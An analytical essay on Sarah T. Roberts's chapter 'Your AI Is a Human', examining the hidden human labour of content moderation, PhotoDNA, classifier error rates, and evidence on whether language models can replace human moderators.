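# Sarah T. Roberts's "Your AI Is a Human" and the dispute over automation claims

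## Roberts, the work of content moderation and the 2021 book

"Your AI Is a Human" is an essay by Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles. MIT Press published it in March 2021 as the second chapter of Mullaney, Peters and colleagues' *Your Computer Is on Fire*, a collection of critical essays on computing. The essay is about the human work inside systems that companies sell as artificial intelligence. Its main example is content moderation, which means deciding which user-generated content (text, images, video and comments) may stay on a platform. Roberts had studied the people who screen this content for a decade before the chapter appeared, and she takes much of what she found as given.

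### From a newspaper story to a research field

Roberts took a degree in French and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Sarah Roberts*, worked in information technology for 15 years before she turned to research. In the summer of 2010, as a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, she read a short New York Times report on Caleris, a call-centre company in rural Iowa. Its hourly staff screened uploads for large websites, and the obscenity and cruelty they saw was wearing them down. Roberts's dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (2014), opens with that article. She asked colleagues and professors who studied digital media whether they knew of such a job, and none did. In a later talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Behind the Screen*, she recalled that they then asked, "don't computers do that?" The title of her 2021 chapter, "Your AI Is a Human", contradicts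 their guess.

She named the job commercial content moderation, meaning the paid screening of user-generated content on behalf of companies. The word "commercial" distinguishes it from the work of volunteers, who had moderated online communities since before the web. Roberts, online since 1993, knew that world firsthand. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019), a review of her later book, recounts that those moderators belonged to the communities they looked after and were known to everyone there. The staff in Iowa were strangers to the users whose posts they judged.

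Roberts had difficulty finding such people to interview. She put up flyers near Caleris and talked to local librarians, but nobody volunteered. She then sought interviewees through acquaintances and sent unsolicited messages to firms that advertised moderation services. The dissertation draws on interviews with seven people between June 2012 and January 2013. Three were current or former contract workers at a large Silicon Valley company that she calls MegaTech. Two worked for OnlineExperts, a Canadian firm that manages other companies' social media. One was its chief operations officer, who lived in Mexico, and the other was a moderator in Scotland. The last two were a former community manager and an executive from a digital news company on the US East Coast. All the names are pseudonyms because several interviewees were breaking nondisclosure agreements by talking to her.

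That sample is too small and uneven to show how common any one experience was, but it can show in detail how the work ran at a few firms. As far as Roberts knew, no academic had interviewed these workers before.

Her 2019 book, *Behind the Screen: Content Moderation in the Shadows of Social Media* (Yale University Press), extended her research to the Philippines, where she interviewed a group of moderators in Quezon City, part of Metro Manila. By then she had moved to UCLA after three years at Western University in Ontario. According to her UCLA faculty profile, she was a staff researcher at Twitter in 2022.

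Roberts had already extended her argument from moderation to automation in general in her 2014 dissertation. One chapter discusses Google's project to digitise books, including scans that accidentally show the fingers of the workers who made them. Most people, she wrote, would assume that a machine did the scanning.

### One post's way through moderation

Around 2020, large platforms could use software to check an uploaded video by hash matching before any person looked at it. The software computes a numerical fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of files already known to be forbidden. Some kinds of fingerprint tolerate small changes, so a resized copy still matches. If the software finds a match, the platform can block the upload at once. Because the method doesn't analyze what a video shows, it fails on videos that nobody has catalogued. Roberts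 told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that matching works well against child sexual abuse material because the people who trade in it recirculate so much of it. One of her MegaTech interviewees had also noticed that most of what he reported was re-uploaded material that the authorities already had on file.

Screening new material requires a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate whether content breaks a rule. People supply the labels, and moderators' past decisions are an obvious source. The classifier scores each video, and a company can automatically remove those above a high threshold, send a middle band to human reviewers and leave the rest alone.

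Thresholds are hard to set because forbidden posts are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day, 1,000 of which break a rule, and its classifier catches 900 of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It will flag 10,890 videos, and someone will have to sort through them to find the roughly one in twelve that break a rule. This arithmetic would explain an observation that Roberts passed on in the same talk, that when companies used algorithmic tools on their content, the tools flagged so much that the companies needed more reviewers.

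If neither check stops the video, it goes live. Roberts (2016) pointed out in *Commercial Content Moderation* that on many platforms no moderator sees a post until a user flags it. Removing a forbidden video therefore begins with a user's unpaid work. Platforms have little choice because so much video is uploaded. YouTube was taking in 100 hours of video a minute, according to a figure Roberts cited in 2014. Watching all of it at normal speed would have taken 18,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

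Flagged videos go into a queue for a moderator to review. The closest description of that work comes from the MegaTech interviews in Roberts's dissertation, which date from 2012 and 2013. By 2020 more software was used before the queue and more of the review was outsourced, but the interviews remain a good guide to the human step. Videos arrived in batches of ten. The software showed 30 or 40 still images from each one, so the moderator seldom had to press play, and a keystroke applied one of the company's rules. Max Breen, a 24-year-old history graduate, got through 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, or one every 14 to 19 seconds over eight hours without breaks. Harder cases left the main queue. A video in Hungarian went to a Hungarian speaker, a suicide threat went to the policy staff, and a hot key sent suspected child abuse straight to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children,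 an American clearing house for such reports.

The moderators applied a written policy that ran to dozens of pages. MegaTech kept it secret, arguing that users who knew the exact rules would get around them. Full-time employees wrote the policy and contractors enforced it. Breen repeatedly objected to a rule that blackface was not hate speech by default; the policy staff listened but never changed it. His colleague Josh Santos could not see why gory footage from the war in Syria stayed up while similar footage from Mexico's drug war came down, and was told that Mexico was not newsworthy enough.

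Later rules were even more detailed. Roberts gave the Council on Foreign Relations the example of instructions based on how much of an image was flesh-coloured, with exceptions for breastfeeding and exceptions to those exceptions. She said such rules left workers very little freedom. They contributed by keeping all the rules in mind at once and recognising what they were looking at. Roberts thought computers did this badly, though it is narrower than what "human judgment" usually suggests.

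If the moderator removes the video, the uploader can ask the company to review the decision. Facebook and YouTube both allowed such appeals by 2020.

### Who did the work, and what it did to them

Roberts sorted the worksites into four kinds. In-house moderators worked on the platform's premises, often on another firm's payroll. Boutique agencies looked after comment sections and Facebook pages for newspapers and consumer brands. One such agency, OnlineExperts, had 260 people working from home and paid its moderators about ten dollars an hour. Call centres, especially in the Philippines, took on moderation alongside customer service. People on microlabour websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk judged images one at a time, and a 2011 listing offered one cent per image. Rochelle LaPlante, a freelance moderator paid by the piece, told The World's *Social media's dirty job* (2017) that she had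 to work fast enough to make it worth her time and still do it well. A single platform might use several of these kinds of worksite at once.

Nobody has a firm count of the workforce. Roberts estimated it at perhaps 100,000 people worldwide, extrapolating from figures that Google and Facebook had published, and thought this might be low. The Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2019) gives 150,000.

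The three MegaTech workers were better off than most moderators. They were graduates of well-known universities, the pay was good for a first job, and Santos was making three times what he had earned waiting tables. But they were contractors on one-year terms, and could return for only one more year after a compulsory three-month break. The job did not provide health insurance, so they could not use the climbing wall in the lobby. Breen and Santos supposed that the company limited the contracts because nobody should do the work for longer. Roberts suspected that it also did so because a team that turns over every year is unlikely to organise, and because any harm that surfaced later would do so after the worker had left.

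All three told Roberts that the work had not affected them much, but went on to describe ways it had. Breen gained weight and drank more. After months of footage from the Arab Spring, he tried to break up with his girlfriend and realised as they talked that the job was the problem. A year after leaving, he called the damage permanent. Three months into the job, Caitlyn Brooks went to a group session with visiting psychologists and came out more stressed. The community manager at the news company, who read misogynist and homophobic comments all day, kept checking the site when she was off duty so that others would not have to see them. She called herself a "sin-eater", after the villagers in English and Welsh folklore who took on the sins of the dead by eating bread passed over the body.

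The work also brought satisfaction. Santos had pushed through a faster way to alert the authorities to suicide threats, which he said prevented nine deaths. In an interview with UCLA about the 2019 book, Roberts said that exploitation was an important part of the story but not the whole story, and that she also wanted to record the workers' pride.

Journalists found similar harm among other moderators, often working on worse terms. Salon (2014), summarising Adrian Chen's reporting on contract moderators, described wages of $300 to $500 a month, as well as insomnia, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Casey Newton of The Verge (2019) interviewed people who moderated Facebook for the contractor Cognizant. They said that pressure to keep quiet about the job, even with family, left them more isolated and anxious. Interviews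 like these establish that the work injures some moderators, but not at what rate. Roberts wrote in 2014 that the long-term effects were unknown and that measuring them would require following workers for years.

The industry didn't conceal its workers from everyone, though. Firms that sold moderation advertised the people who did it. OnlineExperts pitched "human-powered moderation" to its clients and stressed that it used no robots or filters. The Iowa company's slogan was "Outsource to Iowa, not India." A business buying moderation could easily learn that people would do the job, while the platforms' users were left to assume otherwise.

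### *Your Computer Is on Fire*

Roberts's chapter appeared in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, a collection edited by Thomas S. Mullaney, Benjamin Peters, Mar Hicks and Kavita Philip, all scholars of the history and culture of computing. The book grew out of two conferences at Stanford University and one at the Computer History Museum in California. Her chapter is in the first part, "Nothing Is Virtual", and follows Nathan Ensmenger's essay "The Cloud Is a Factory". Mullaney explains the heading in the introduction, writing that whatever happens online happens offline first and often involves people whose labour is "kept deliberately invisible". His examples include content moderators, cable layers, miners and recyclers of electronic waste.

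"Your AI Is a Human" follows the editors' rule for titles. Mullaney writes that each essay takes the form of a "direct and uncompromising declaration of fact". The contributors argue that the cloud is a factory, not that it "can be thought of" as one, and he gives Roberts's title as his next example. He welcomed disagreement, but he thought that critics of technology had hedged too often and left readers wondering whether they meant what they wrote.

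The rule excludes the easiest defence of the title, that it is only a figure of speech. Read most literally, the title is false, because a program that compares fingerprints is not a person. A more modest reading, still a claim of fact, is that systems sold as AI deliver what their sellers promise only because people do part of the work. Mullaney's own wording outside the titles is closer to this. He writes of the human labour behind "so many" ostensibly automated systems, not all of them, and a note to the introduction gives one of the book's subjects as "human-in-the-loop content moderation", in which software and people share the job. The title's bluntness is also partly house style, since the rule covered all sixteen chapters. How strong a claim Roberts herself would make has to be judged from the chapter's argument.

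## What the essay argues

"Your AI Is a Human" is a chapter of about twenty pages in the collection by Mullaney and colleagues. No open copy seems to exist, so the order of its argument is uncertain, but several people have summarised or quoted it. The fullest account comes from getAbstract, a company that sells book summaries, which condensed the whole collection into eight pages and merged some chapters. *Humans Make the Calls* (2024), a student's post on an Emory University site, briefly summarises the chapter before turning to AI-generated images. Roberts also discussed much of the same material in a companion chapter and in talks and interviews.

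Roberts makes four main claims: AI relies on human labour now (reliance), it always will (permanence), companies hide that labour (concealment), and hiding it lets them avoid responsibility for what their systems do (accountability).

The most quotable statement of the argument is that AI "will always be both made up of and reliant upon human intelligence and intervention". getAbstract doesn't name the contributor who wrote this, but prints it in a passage on content moderation, so it is very probably from Roberts. *Your AI is a Human (But Not Like That)*, a Cybernetic Forests lecture that borrows Roberts's title, credits Mar Hicks with the sentence that the major platforms are "incapable of governing their properties with computational, AI-based means alone". Hicks did discuss Facebook and Twitter in an introduction to the book, but the sentence fits Roberts's subject better, and she may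 well have written it. The careful use of "alone" limits the sentence to the platforms' current reliance on people and leaves open whether that will change.

### What the software left to people

Roberts disputed that automated tools could do all the work of moderation, though she did not deny that platforms automated a good deal of it. The tools that getAbstract lists range from simple filters for keywords, web links and network addresses to hash matching, pixel analysis, machine learning and software that estimates the mood of a text. Software could pick out an image that might be pornographic, but a person had to decide whether it showed the abuse of a child. Roberts had made a similar distinction in her 2019 book. *Recovering Tech's Humanity* (Sylvain, 2019) cites her view that some moderation suits "machine-automated filtering" while most requires people with high-level cognitive skills.

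In 2010 Roberts visited a computer vision laboratory at the University of Illinois and asked a researcher whether computers could do the work she had just read about. He pointed to an oak table and said his group was trying to get a computer to recognize it as a table. Roberts told this story in her talk at the Council on Foreign Relations and added that the field had since moved far beyond that, but she thought the basic difficulty remained. Programs usually match patterns, so they do best with material already on file and worst with posts that exist nowhere else or use symbols only a cultural insider would understand.

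The companies' own hiring supports Roberts's argument. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all took on more moderators after scandals over election interference, fake accounts and automated recommendations, according to getAbstract. Roberts gave two more examples in her talk. Facebook added staff for Myanmar after heavy criticism for not having suitable people there, and a new German law meant platforms suddenly needed a call centre of people who knew the country and its language. These companies had every reason to prefer software, so their decision to hire people is strong evidence that AI could not do the work at the time. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a company in a crisis uses whatever remedy is available, and hiring Burmese speakers is quicker than building a good classifier for Burmese.

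### PhotoDNA

The hardest case for Roberts is PhotoDNA, the automated tool that worked best. Her companion chapter, *Abuse* (Roberts, 2021), examines this hash-matching system, which platforms use against images of child sexual abuse. It grew out of a meeting in 2008 to which Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children invited Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. Farid heard repeatedly that day how hard it would be to remove the material without interfering with the companies' business. The companies could have slowed down uploads or paid for more moderators, but he saw that neither option was open to discussion. He also doubted that a technical solution was possible. One was possible because the same pictures kept reappearing and the National Center already held about a million images and videos, so a program could recognise known pictures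 without having to understand new ones.

An ordinary hash is little use for this, because changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint, and many of the copies in circulation have been edited or compressed. Farid needed a fingerprint that would survive such changes. Systems of this kind typically shrink every picture to a standard size, discard the colour and record the pattern of light and dark across a grid. Suppose a fingerprint has just four brightness values: 200, 50, 120 and 80. A compressed copy might give 198, 52, 119 and 80. To compare the two, the software squares the four differences, adds them up and takes the square root, to get a distance of 3. An unrelated picture with values of 90, 140, 60 and 210 is about 202 away. If the software treats any distance below 10 as a match, it catches the copy and ignores the other picture. Real fingerprints have many more values, and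 a higher threshold catches more of the heavily edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

Microsoft launched PhotoDNA in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Farid, whom Roberts quotes at length, reported that in 2016 the system removed more than 10 million images using a database of about 80,000, with no disputed removals. That is an average of about 125 removals per reference image. The lack of disputes is limited evidence of accuracy, since few people would want to draw attention to such an accusation. The total also doesn't show what share of the images in circulation the system caught. The database had less than a tenth as many images as the National Center had files eight years earlier, and Farid thought it could just as easily be a thousand times larger.

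Like other hash matching, PhotoDNA misses new images. These still reached moderators, and every moderator Roberts had spoken to in nine years of research had dealt with child abuse material. But she credited the system with sparing them the known images, which she called "one of the most difficult aspects of the job". It also changed the ratio of human to automated work. Someone has to look at an image and classify it before it enters the database, but after that, on the 2016 figures, software removes 125 copies without anyone looking again. Calling PhotoDNA "a human" is therefore fair as a description of how the database was built, but not of how later copies are removed.

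### How long is "always"?

PhotoDNA shows that the claim of permanence has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, AI will always depend on people because people wrote the program and chose and labelled the examples. PhotoDNA would still depend on human intelligence in this sense if every moderator left tomorrow. The same is true of a pocket calculator, so the weak reading, though true, can't establish whether platforms will go on needing moderators. On the strong reading, people will have to keep deciding individual cases for as long as the system runs. This would matter a great deal to moderators, but it would be false if classifiers learned to judge new posts well enough to work without them. The quoted sentence covers both readings, since "made up of" human intelligence fits the weak one and "reliant upon" human intervention suggests the strong one.

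Roberts's reasons in "Abuse" are about the present. She wrote that AI could not yet reliably take over moderation entirely, on "both technological and economic grounds". Technically, much of what users post is new and combines images, symbols and cultural references whose meaning depends on the combination. Economically, it was still cheaper to pay a person to look at such a post, if anyone flagged it. She made the related point in her talk that only a few firms in the world had the money, staff and know-how to build the tools at all. This is a good case for reliance on people around 2020, but it does not support "always", because software improves and gets cheaper, and a small firm that cannot build a classifier may be able to rent one.

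Roberts herself allowed for this in the last sentence of "Abuse", where she writes that automated tools "may one day largely supersede" the people who remove content by hand. The two chapters came out in the same year, so she probably hadn't changed her mind. Strictly speaking, they are compatible, because "largely" leaves some people in place, and a platform that needs 50 moderators where it once needed 10,000 still relies on human intervention. But permanence in this sense would be true even if nearly every moderator lost their job, and few readers would guess that from the title.

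Roberts told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that people in Silicon Valley tended to see human moderators as a stopgap until computers were ready, and that she disagreed. People close to the operations had told her candidly that "there's never going to be a moment where we let the machine loose" without human oversight. Mind Matters' *Will AI Take Over Content Moderation?* (2022) also drew on her account of what candid insiders think, and took her answer to be no. But its question was whether AI could *completely* replace moderators, which makes a no much easier to defend.

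Oversight also takes far fewer people than deciding every case. People set the thresholds, check samples of decisions, hear appeals and step in when a new kind of post appears. The insiders may well be right that this work will last, but their prediction is not clear evidence of a limit on AI, because a company could keep people in that role to satisfy regulators or its own lawyers long after the software could work without them.

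A better argument for "always" concerns values. *Humans Make the Calls*, citing page 65 of the chapter, reports that Roberts warns against overstating the benefits of machine learning, playing down its shortcomings and forgetting that computers make no value judgments. MegaTech, for example, decided to leave up gory footage from Syria but remove similar footage from Mexico. No amount of data would reveal whether that was correct, because the company was choosing what it valued. Somebody has to make such choices, however good the software gets. But once the policy staff had decided that Mexico was not newsworthy enough, the moderator's task was to recognise footage of Mexico's drug war, and software might learn to do that. On this argument, there will always be work for the people who write the rules and settle unforeseen cases, but perhaps not for the contractors who enforced the rules.

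### Who answers for the decisions

Concealment and accountability don't depend on what future software can do. Roberts first suspected that companies meant to keep moderation work out of sight when she found that her professors didn't know about it, and by the time of her talk she was sure. Nondisclosure agreements are routine in Silicon Valley, but Roberts said that companies took them especially seriously with moderators. She also had an unexpected sign that the company she called MegaTech was typical, because people from about six companies had told her they were certain it was theirs.

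Users could see little of the process. In "Abuse", Roberts cites a study by Sarah Myers West, who found that users made up "folk theories" of how and why platforms removed their posts because they had no authoritative explanation.

Companies were already becoming less secretive about their moderators when the chapter appeared. Google and Facebook had begun to publish figures for their moderation workforces, and in May 2019 Facebook announced a minimum of $15 an hour for contract moderators in the United States. Neither company was hiding that it used human moderators. It is more defensible to claim that companies obscured how they divided the work between people and software, so that an ordinary user had little way of knowing which had taken down a post.

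This matters for accountability because a reporter cannot interview a program. In her talk, Roberts granted that companies had an honest reason to automate, since people could review only a tiny portion of what users posted. But she suspected they had other motives too, because automation replaces moderators who could resist a policy or tell journalists, academics and regulators about it. She thought that companies had presented moderation as a secondary activity from the start partly because they "didn't want to be accountable" for decisions they still wanted to control. She recalled that in the documentary *The Cleaners*, a senior Google lawyer named Nicole Wong was up one night deciding what should stay online. A legislator could ask Wong for her reasons, but it is much harder to find out who chose the rules and thresholds behind an automated removal.

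The humans in Roberts's title are not necessarily badly paid. According to the notes to a later interview on Speaking Out of Place, the hidden people behind AI include executives and business managers, who direct it to promote their brands.

This mostly protects companies from blame. American law already gave them wide discretion, since Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely shields platforms from lawsuits over what they leave up or take down, whether a person or a program made the decision. In the introduction to Mullaney and colleagues, Hicks goes much further and credits Roberts with showing that the fiction of neutral platforms "has effectively destroyed the public commons". Evidence about how moderation works cannot establish such a broad claim.

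PhotoDNA raises an unusual accountability problem. The public cannot inspect its database, for obvious reasons, and Roberts calls it an archive that exists expressly not to be seen. Few people would dispute what belongs in it, but she notes that other material, such as "terrorism" content, was going into similar repositories. People disagree about what counts as terrorism, and a mistaken entry in a shared database could lead every platform using that database to remove the same video.

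The philosopher Michael Randall Barnes, who cites Roberts's 2019 book, works out the link between concealment and accountability in more detail in *Online Extremism, AI, and (Human) Content Moderation* (2022). He calls the promise of better AI a form of propaganda. He borrows the philosopher Jason Stanley's idea of "undermining propaganda", which is a contribution to public debate that seems to embody an ideal but tends to erode it. A company that offers AI as the answer to violent posts appears to take a moral problem seriously, but it turns the problem into a technical one, and the moderators and their injuries drop out of the discussion. Barnes adds that this happens whether or not executives are sincere, and that Mark Zuckerberg may honestly believe in the power of AI. This makes the accountability claim easier to defend, since nobody has to prove an intention to deceive.

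Barnes also quotes, but does not answer, the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's suggestion that, given what moderation does to people, automating it may be the only ethical option, even if the software does it poorly. This objection is awkward for Roberts because her own interviews are part of the evidence of harm. Her best reply is that companies could also spare moderators by taking in less material. Roberts argues in "Abuse" that automated removal does little or nothing to stop people uploading abusive material, and that platforms make their money from a constant supply of new posts. She said in her talk that Facebook had perhaps not seriously questioned whether everyone should be able to broadcast live until a gunman streamed the Christchurch mosque shootings on the site in 2019. Restrictions on live broadcasting would reduce the moderators' work without any advance in AI, but they would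 also inconvenience many people who had done nothing wrong.

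## The case for automated moderation and the evidence

Supporters of automated moderation mostly do not address Roberts by name. Their argument begins with volume. Feerst (2022), in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, put YouTube uploads at more than 700,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it at normal speed would take about 90,000 people on eight-hour shifts, five times as many as the upload rate Roberts cited in 2014 would have required. Rare events become routine at this scale. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, quotes a remark from Twitter that a one-in-a-million event happened on the platform 500 times a day.

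Software is also fast enough to check a post before anyone sees it, whereas a moderator who relies on user reports sees it only after the harm has begun. It can apply one reading of a rule everywhere, which thousands of contractors with a long policy document cannot. It can also process images of a beheading without being hurt by them. Feerst, a former head of trust and safety at the publishing site Medium, added that saving a few billion dollars a year on moderation could decide whether a platform was worth running.

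The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares moderation to spam filtering in his letter *Should AI Moderate Social Media*. Email would quickly become unusable without automated filters, and he thinks the worst social media posts need the same treatment. He also points out that, besides deleting a doubtful post or leaving it alone, a platform can show it to fewer people or attach a warning, so that a mistake does less harm.

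Both men saw limits to this. Ng's example is the sentence "Don't let them get away with this", which could be a call for justice or an incitement to violence. Feerst warned against confusing a "subjectivity problem" with an accuracy problem. People can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so engineers can measure and reduce a program's mistakes. If 50 people cannot agree on whether a post is hate speech, automating the decision only produces the same disputed result faster. This weakens the argument from consistency, because a program can consistently apply a reading of the rule that half its users reject.

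### What the 95 percent figure measured

The proponents' best-known figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to a House of Representatives hearing in March 2021. He said that AI did more than 95 percent of Facebook's hate speech removals and identified 98 or 99 percent of the terrorist content the company took down. He also told the hearing that moderators had to consider the intent behind a post, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg said content moderation requires 'nuances'* (2021).

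The 95 percent figure corresponds to the proactive rate Facebook published, which is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. The rate excludes posts that nobody found. If software finds 190 of 1,000 rule-breaking posts and users report another 10, the proactive rate is 95 percent, but 800 posts stay up. If users report none, the rate rises to 100 percent and 810 posts stay up.

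Facebook's real figures may have been worse than in this example. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked documents indicating that the company removed only about 5 percent of hateful content in 2021. That figure and Zuckerberg's could both be accurate. Of 1,000 hateful posts, Facebook would have removed 50, and software would have found 47 or 48 of those first. Zuckerberg's figure is good evidence that software had overtaken users in finding the hate speech Facebook removed, but it doesn't measure how much the company missed or how many innocent posts it took down.

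### Why errors kept people in the process

When forbidden posts are rare, a classifier can catch nearly all of them and still produce mostly false alarms. If 0.1 percent of a billion posts break a rule, a classifier that judges 99 percent of both forbidden and innocent posts correctly will rightly flag 990,000 posts and wrongly flag 9.99 million, so ten of every eleven flags are mistakes. Max Breen, the MegaTech moderator who judged up to 2,000 videos a day, would have needed about 5,500 working days to review all the flagged posts. For even half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to judge 99.9 percent of innocent posts correctly.

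A platform can raise its threshold and flag less, but then it misses more. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, weighs the two errors with the formula

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the miss rate and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With π at 0.1 percent and equal error rates, a miss would have to be 999 times as costly as a false alarm before the two terms balanced. The cheapest model changed with these values. A small one, OLMo-2-7B, came out ahead when harmful content was rare, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B did best under most other conditions. The test sets were small, in English and evenly balanced between harmful and harmless items, so the ranking itself matters less than the fact that it moved.

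YouTube carried out something close to an experiment in 2020, when the pandemic led it to send reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a person checking first. Its published enforcement figures for the quarters before and after were roughly these:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
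| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |

Uploaders appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled from about 25 to 50 percent. The increase is strong evidence that reviewers had been catching many of the software's mistakes before they reached users, and YouTube began bringing reviewers back in September 2020. The 50 percent rate doesn't apply to all removals, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It also doesn't show the best that software could do in 2020, because YouTube had deliberately accepted more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer violations.

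### Language models as moderators

Large language models have changed how automated moderation works. An older classifier may need thousands of new labels when a policy changes. A language model can apply a written policy in its instructions to a post, so the company can change a rule by rewriting a paragraph. This is directly relevant to Roberts's view that moderators contributed by keeping a long list of rules and exceptions in mind at once.

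*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were in a dozen languages, about a third of them in English. The task was brand safety, or deciding whether an advertiser would want to appear beside a video, and it covered three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. Each model received the title, description, images or video, and a transcript of the first minute. It then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single yes was enough to flag the video.

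| | Flags that were correct | Risky videos caught | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |

The best models missed about as little as people did but raised many more false alarms. They also did worse outside English. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and some did the same with a lawn-care video called "grass dealer". The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because a senior colleague from the same team judged their accuracy. But Zefr, which ran the test, sells brand-safety services and left out the most graphic material. The models are also several generations old, so their results are better read as a minimum for what current software can do.

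Tonneau and colleagues set a harder test by using the real mix of posts on a platform. They drew 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022 and had three native speakers label each one. Only 0.29 percent were hateful. No classifier found most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many others, and classifiers performed especially poorly in non-European languages. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Newer models may well do better, but some error will remain with any model because the human labellers agreed only moderately with one another.

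The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2 percent of scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets, a reviewer who read only the top 3,200 would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. That is one in every 22 tweets read, compared with one in 345 across the whole batch. Software can therefore be very useful for choosing what people should read, even where its own decisions are unreliable.

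Another language model could do that second reading. If its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, a second check that was also 99 percent accurate would reduce the 9.99 million wrong flags in the earlier example to about 100,000. The caffeine video suggests that models sometimes make the same mistakes. But *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites Fasching and Lelkes, who found that moderators built on different language models disagreed substantially about the same items. Such disagreement makes moderation less consistent across platforms, but a company could use it to identify posts that need a closer look.

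To decide when a person should review a post, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simpler program to estimate whether a language model's verdict was correct. The language model could return yes, no, unclear evidence, or a gap in the policy. Cases with unclear evidence went to a senior reviewer, and policy gaps went to the people who write the policy. On Zefr's videos, the language models were right in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases, so most posts would never reach a person under this arrangement.

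Sending only low-confidence posts to human reviewers catches a model's errors only if its confidence is low when it is wrong, which isn't always the case. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested classifiers for hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on labels from people made 2 to 14 percent of their errors with more than 90 percent confidence, compared with 11 to 39 percent for those trained on labels from language models. Reviewers who received only low-confidence posts would never see those errors.

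### Is a person still cheaper?

Roberts's economic reason for human review was that paying someone to look at a flagged post cost less than automating the decision. At the prices Levi and colleagues recorded, a human decision cost about 65 cents and one from Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than 4 cents. Prices have since fallen. The TikTok audit used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 36,971 videos for about $50, or roughly a seventh of a cent each, after checking the model against native speakers on 300 of the videos. At that rate, screening a million videos would cost about $1,350, enough to pay Zefr's reviewers to look at about 2,100.

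Running the largest models on every upload can still be too expensive for a platform, as TikTok's engineers found. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes their solution, which uses a small program to select the videos that the language model should check. This cut computing costs to 1.5 percent of what full deployment would have required and raised the volume of automatic moderation by 41 percent.

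The economic argument no longer holds for the price of a decision, but it may still hold when the price of mistakes is included. If the error rates from Zefr's test held for all 1,500 videos, people would have made about 130 fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.0 Flash and cost $918 more, or about $7 for each mistake avoided. Human review is worth paying for only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than that to whoever pays. It obviously is when the video contains a suicide threat, but most companies would choose the cheaper automated review to check for a cigarette in the background of a dance video.

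The cost of an error depends partly on whose losses are counted. Bachar and colleagues estimated it from the customers a business would lose through undetected errors, and set the cost of a human review at about 64 percent of that amount. Under this method, an error that removes a user's post costs the company nothing if the user stays on the platform. A regulator might set the cost of an error much higher, which would make more human review worth its cost.

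Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by hatefulness and early engagement, and people paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, reviewed the top of the list. Preventing 80 percent of the exposure to English-language hate would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue, or some $66 million based on its 2021 sales. Covering all eight languages would have cost 7.9 percent, which is a lot for any company to spend on one category of rule-breaking. Still, the English figure is far below the maximum fine of 10 percent of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. Human review is affordable if software selects what people review, so a platform that drops its reviewers is choosing not to pay for them.

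### What the companies have done

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have and which languages they know. In the first reports, in autumn 2023, YouTube listed 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and X, formerly Twitter, 2,294, according to Reuters. These counts are hard to compare because an English-speaking moderator may handle posts from anywhere, and they predate most of the shift to language models. But YouTube still employed or contracted a very large workforce three years after its experiment. In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, X's reported staff could have prevented only about a quarter of the exposure to hate across six languages. Users of English, French and German would have had meaningful protection, while posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have gone effectively unmoderated. Human moderation at the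 staffing levels platforms provide is a much lower standard than the 98 percent accuracy of Zefr's reviewers.

TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024, most of them in Malaysia, as it moved towards AI moderation, and in August 2025 it told British moderation staff that several hundred more jobs were at risk. Meta has gone furthest in public, announcing in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years as new AI systems proved better than its current methods (Meta, 2026). It reported that in early tests these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and that they worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

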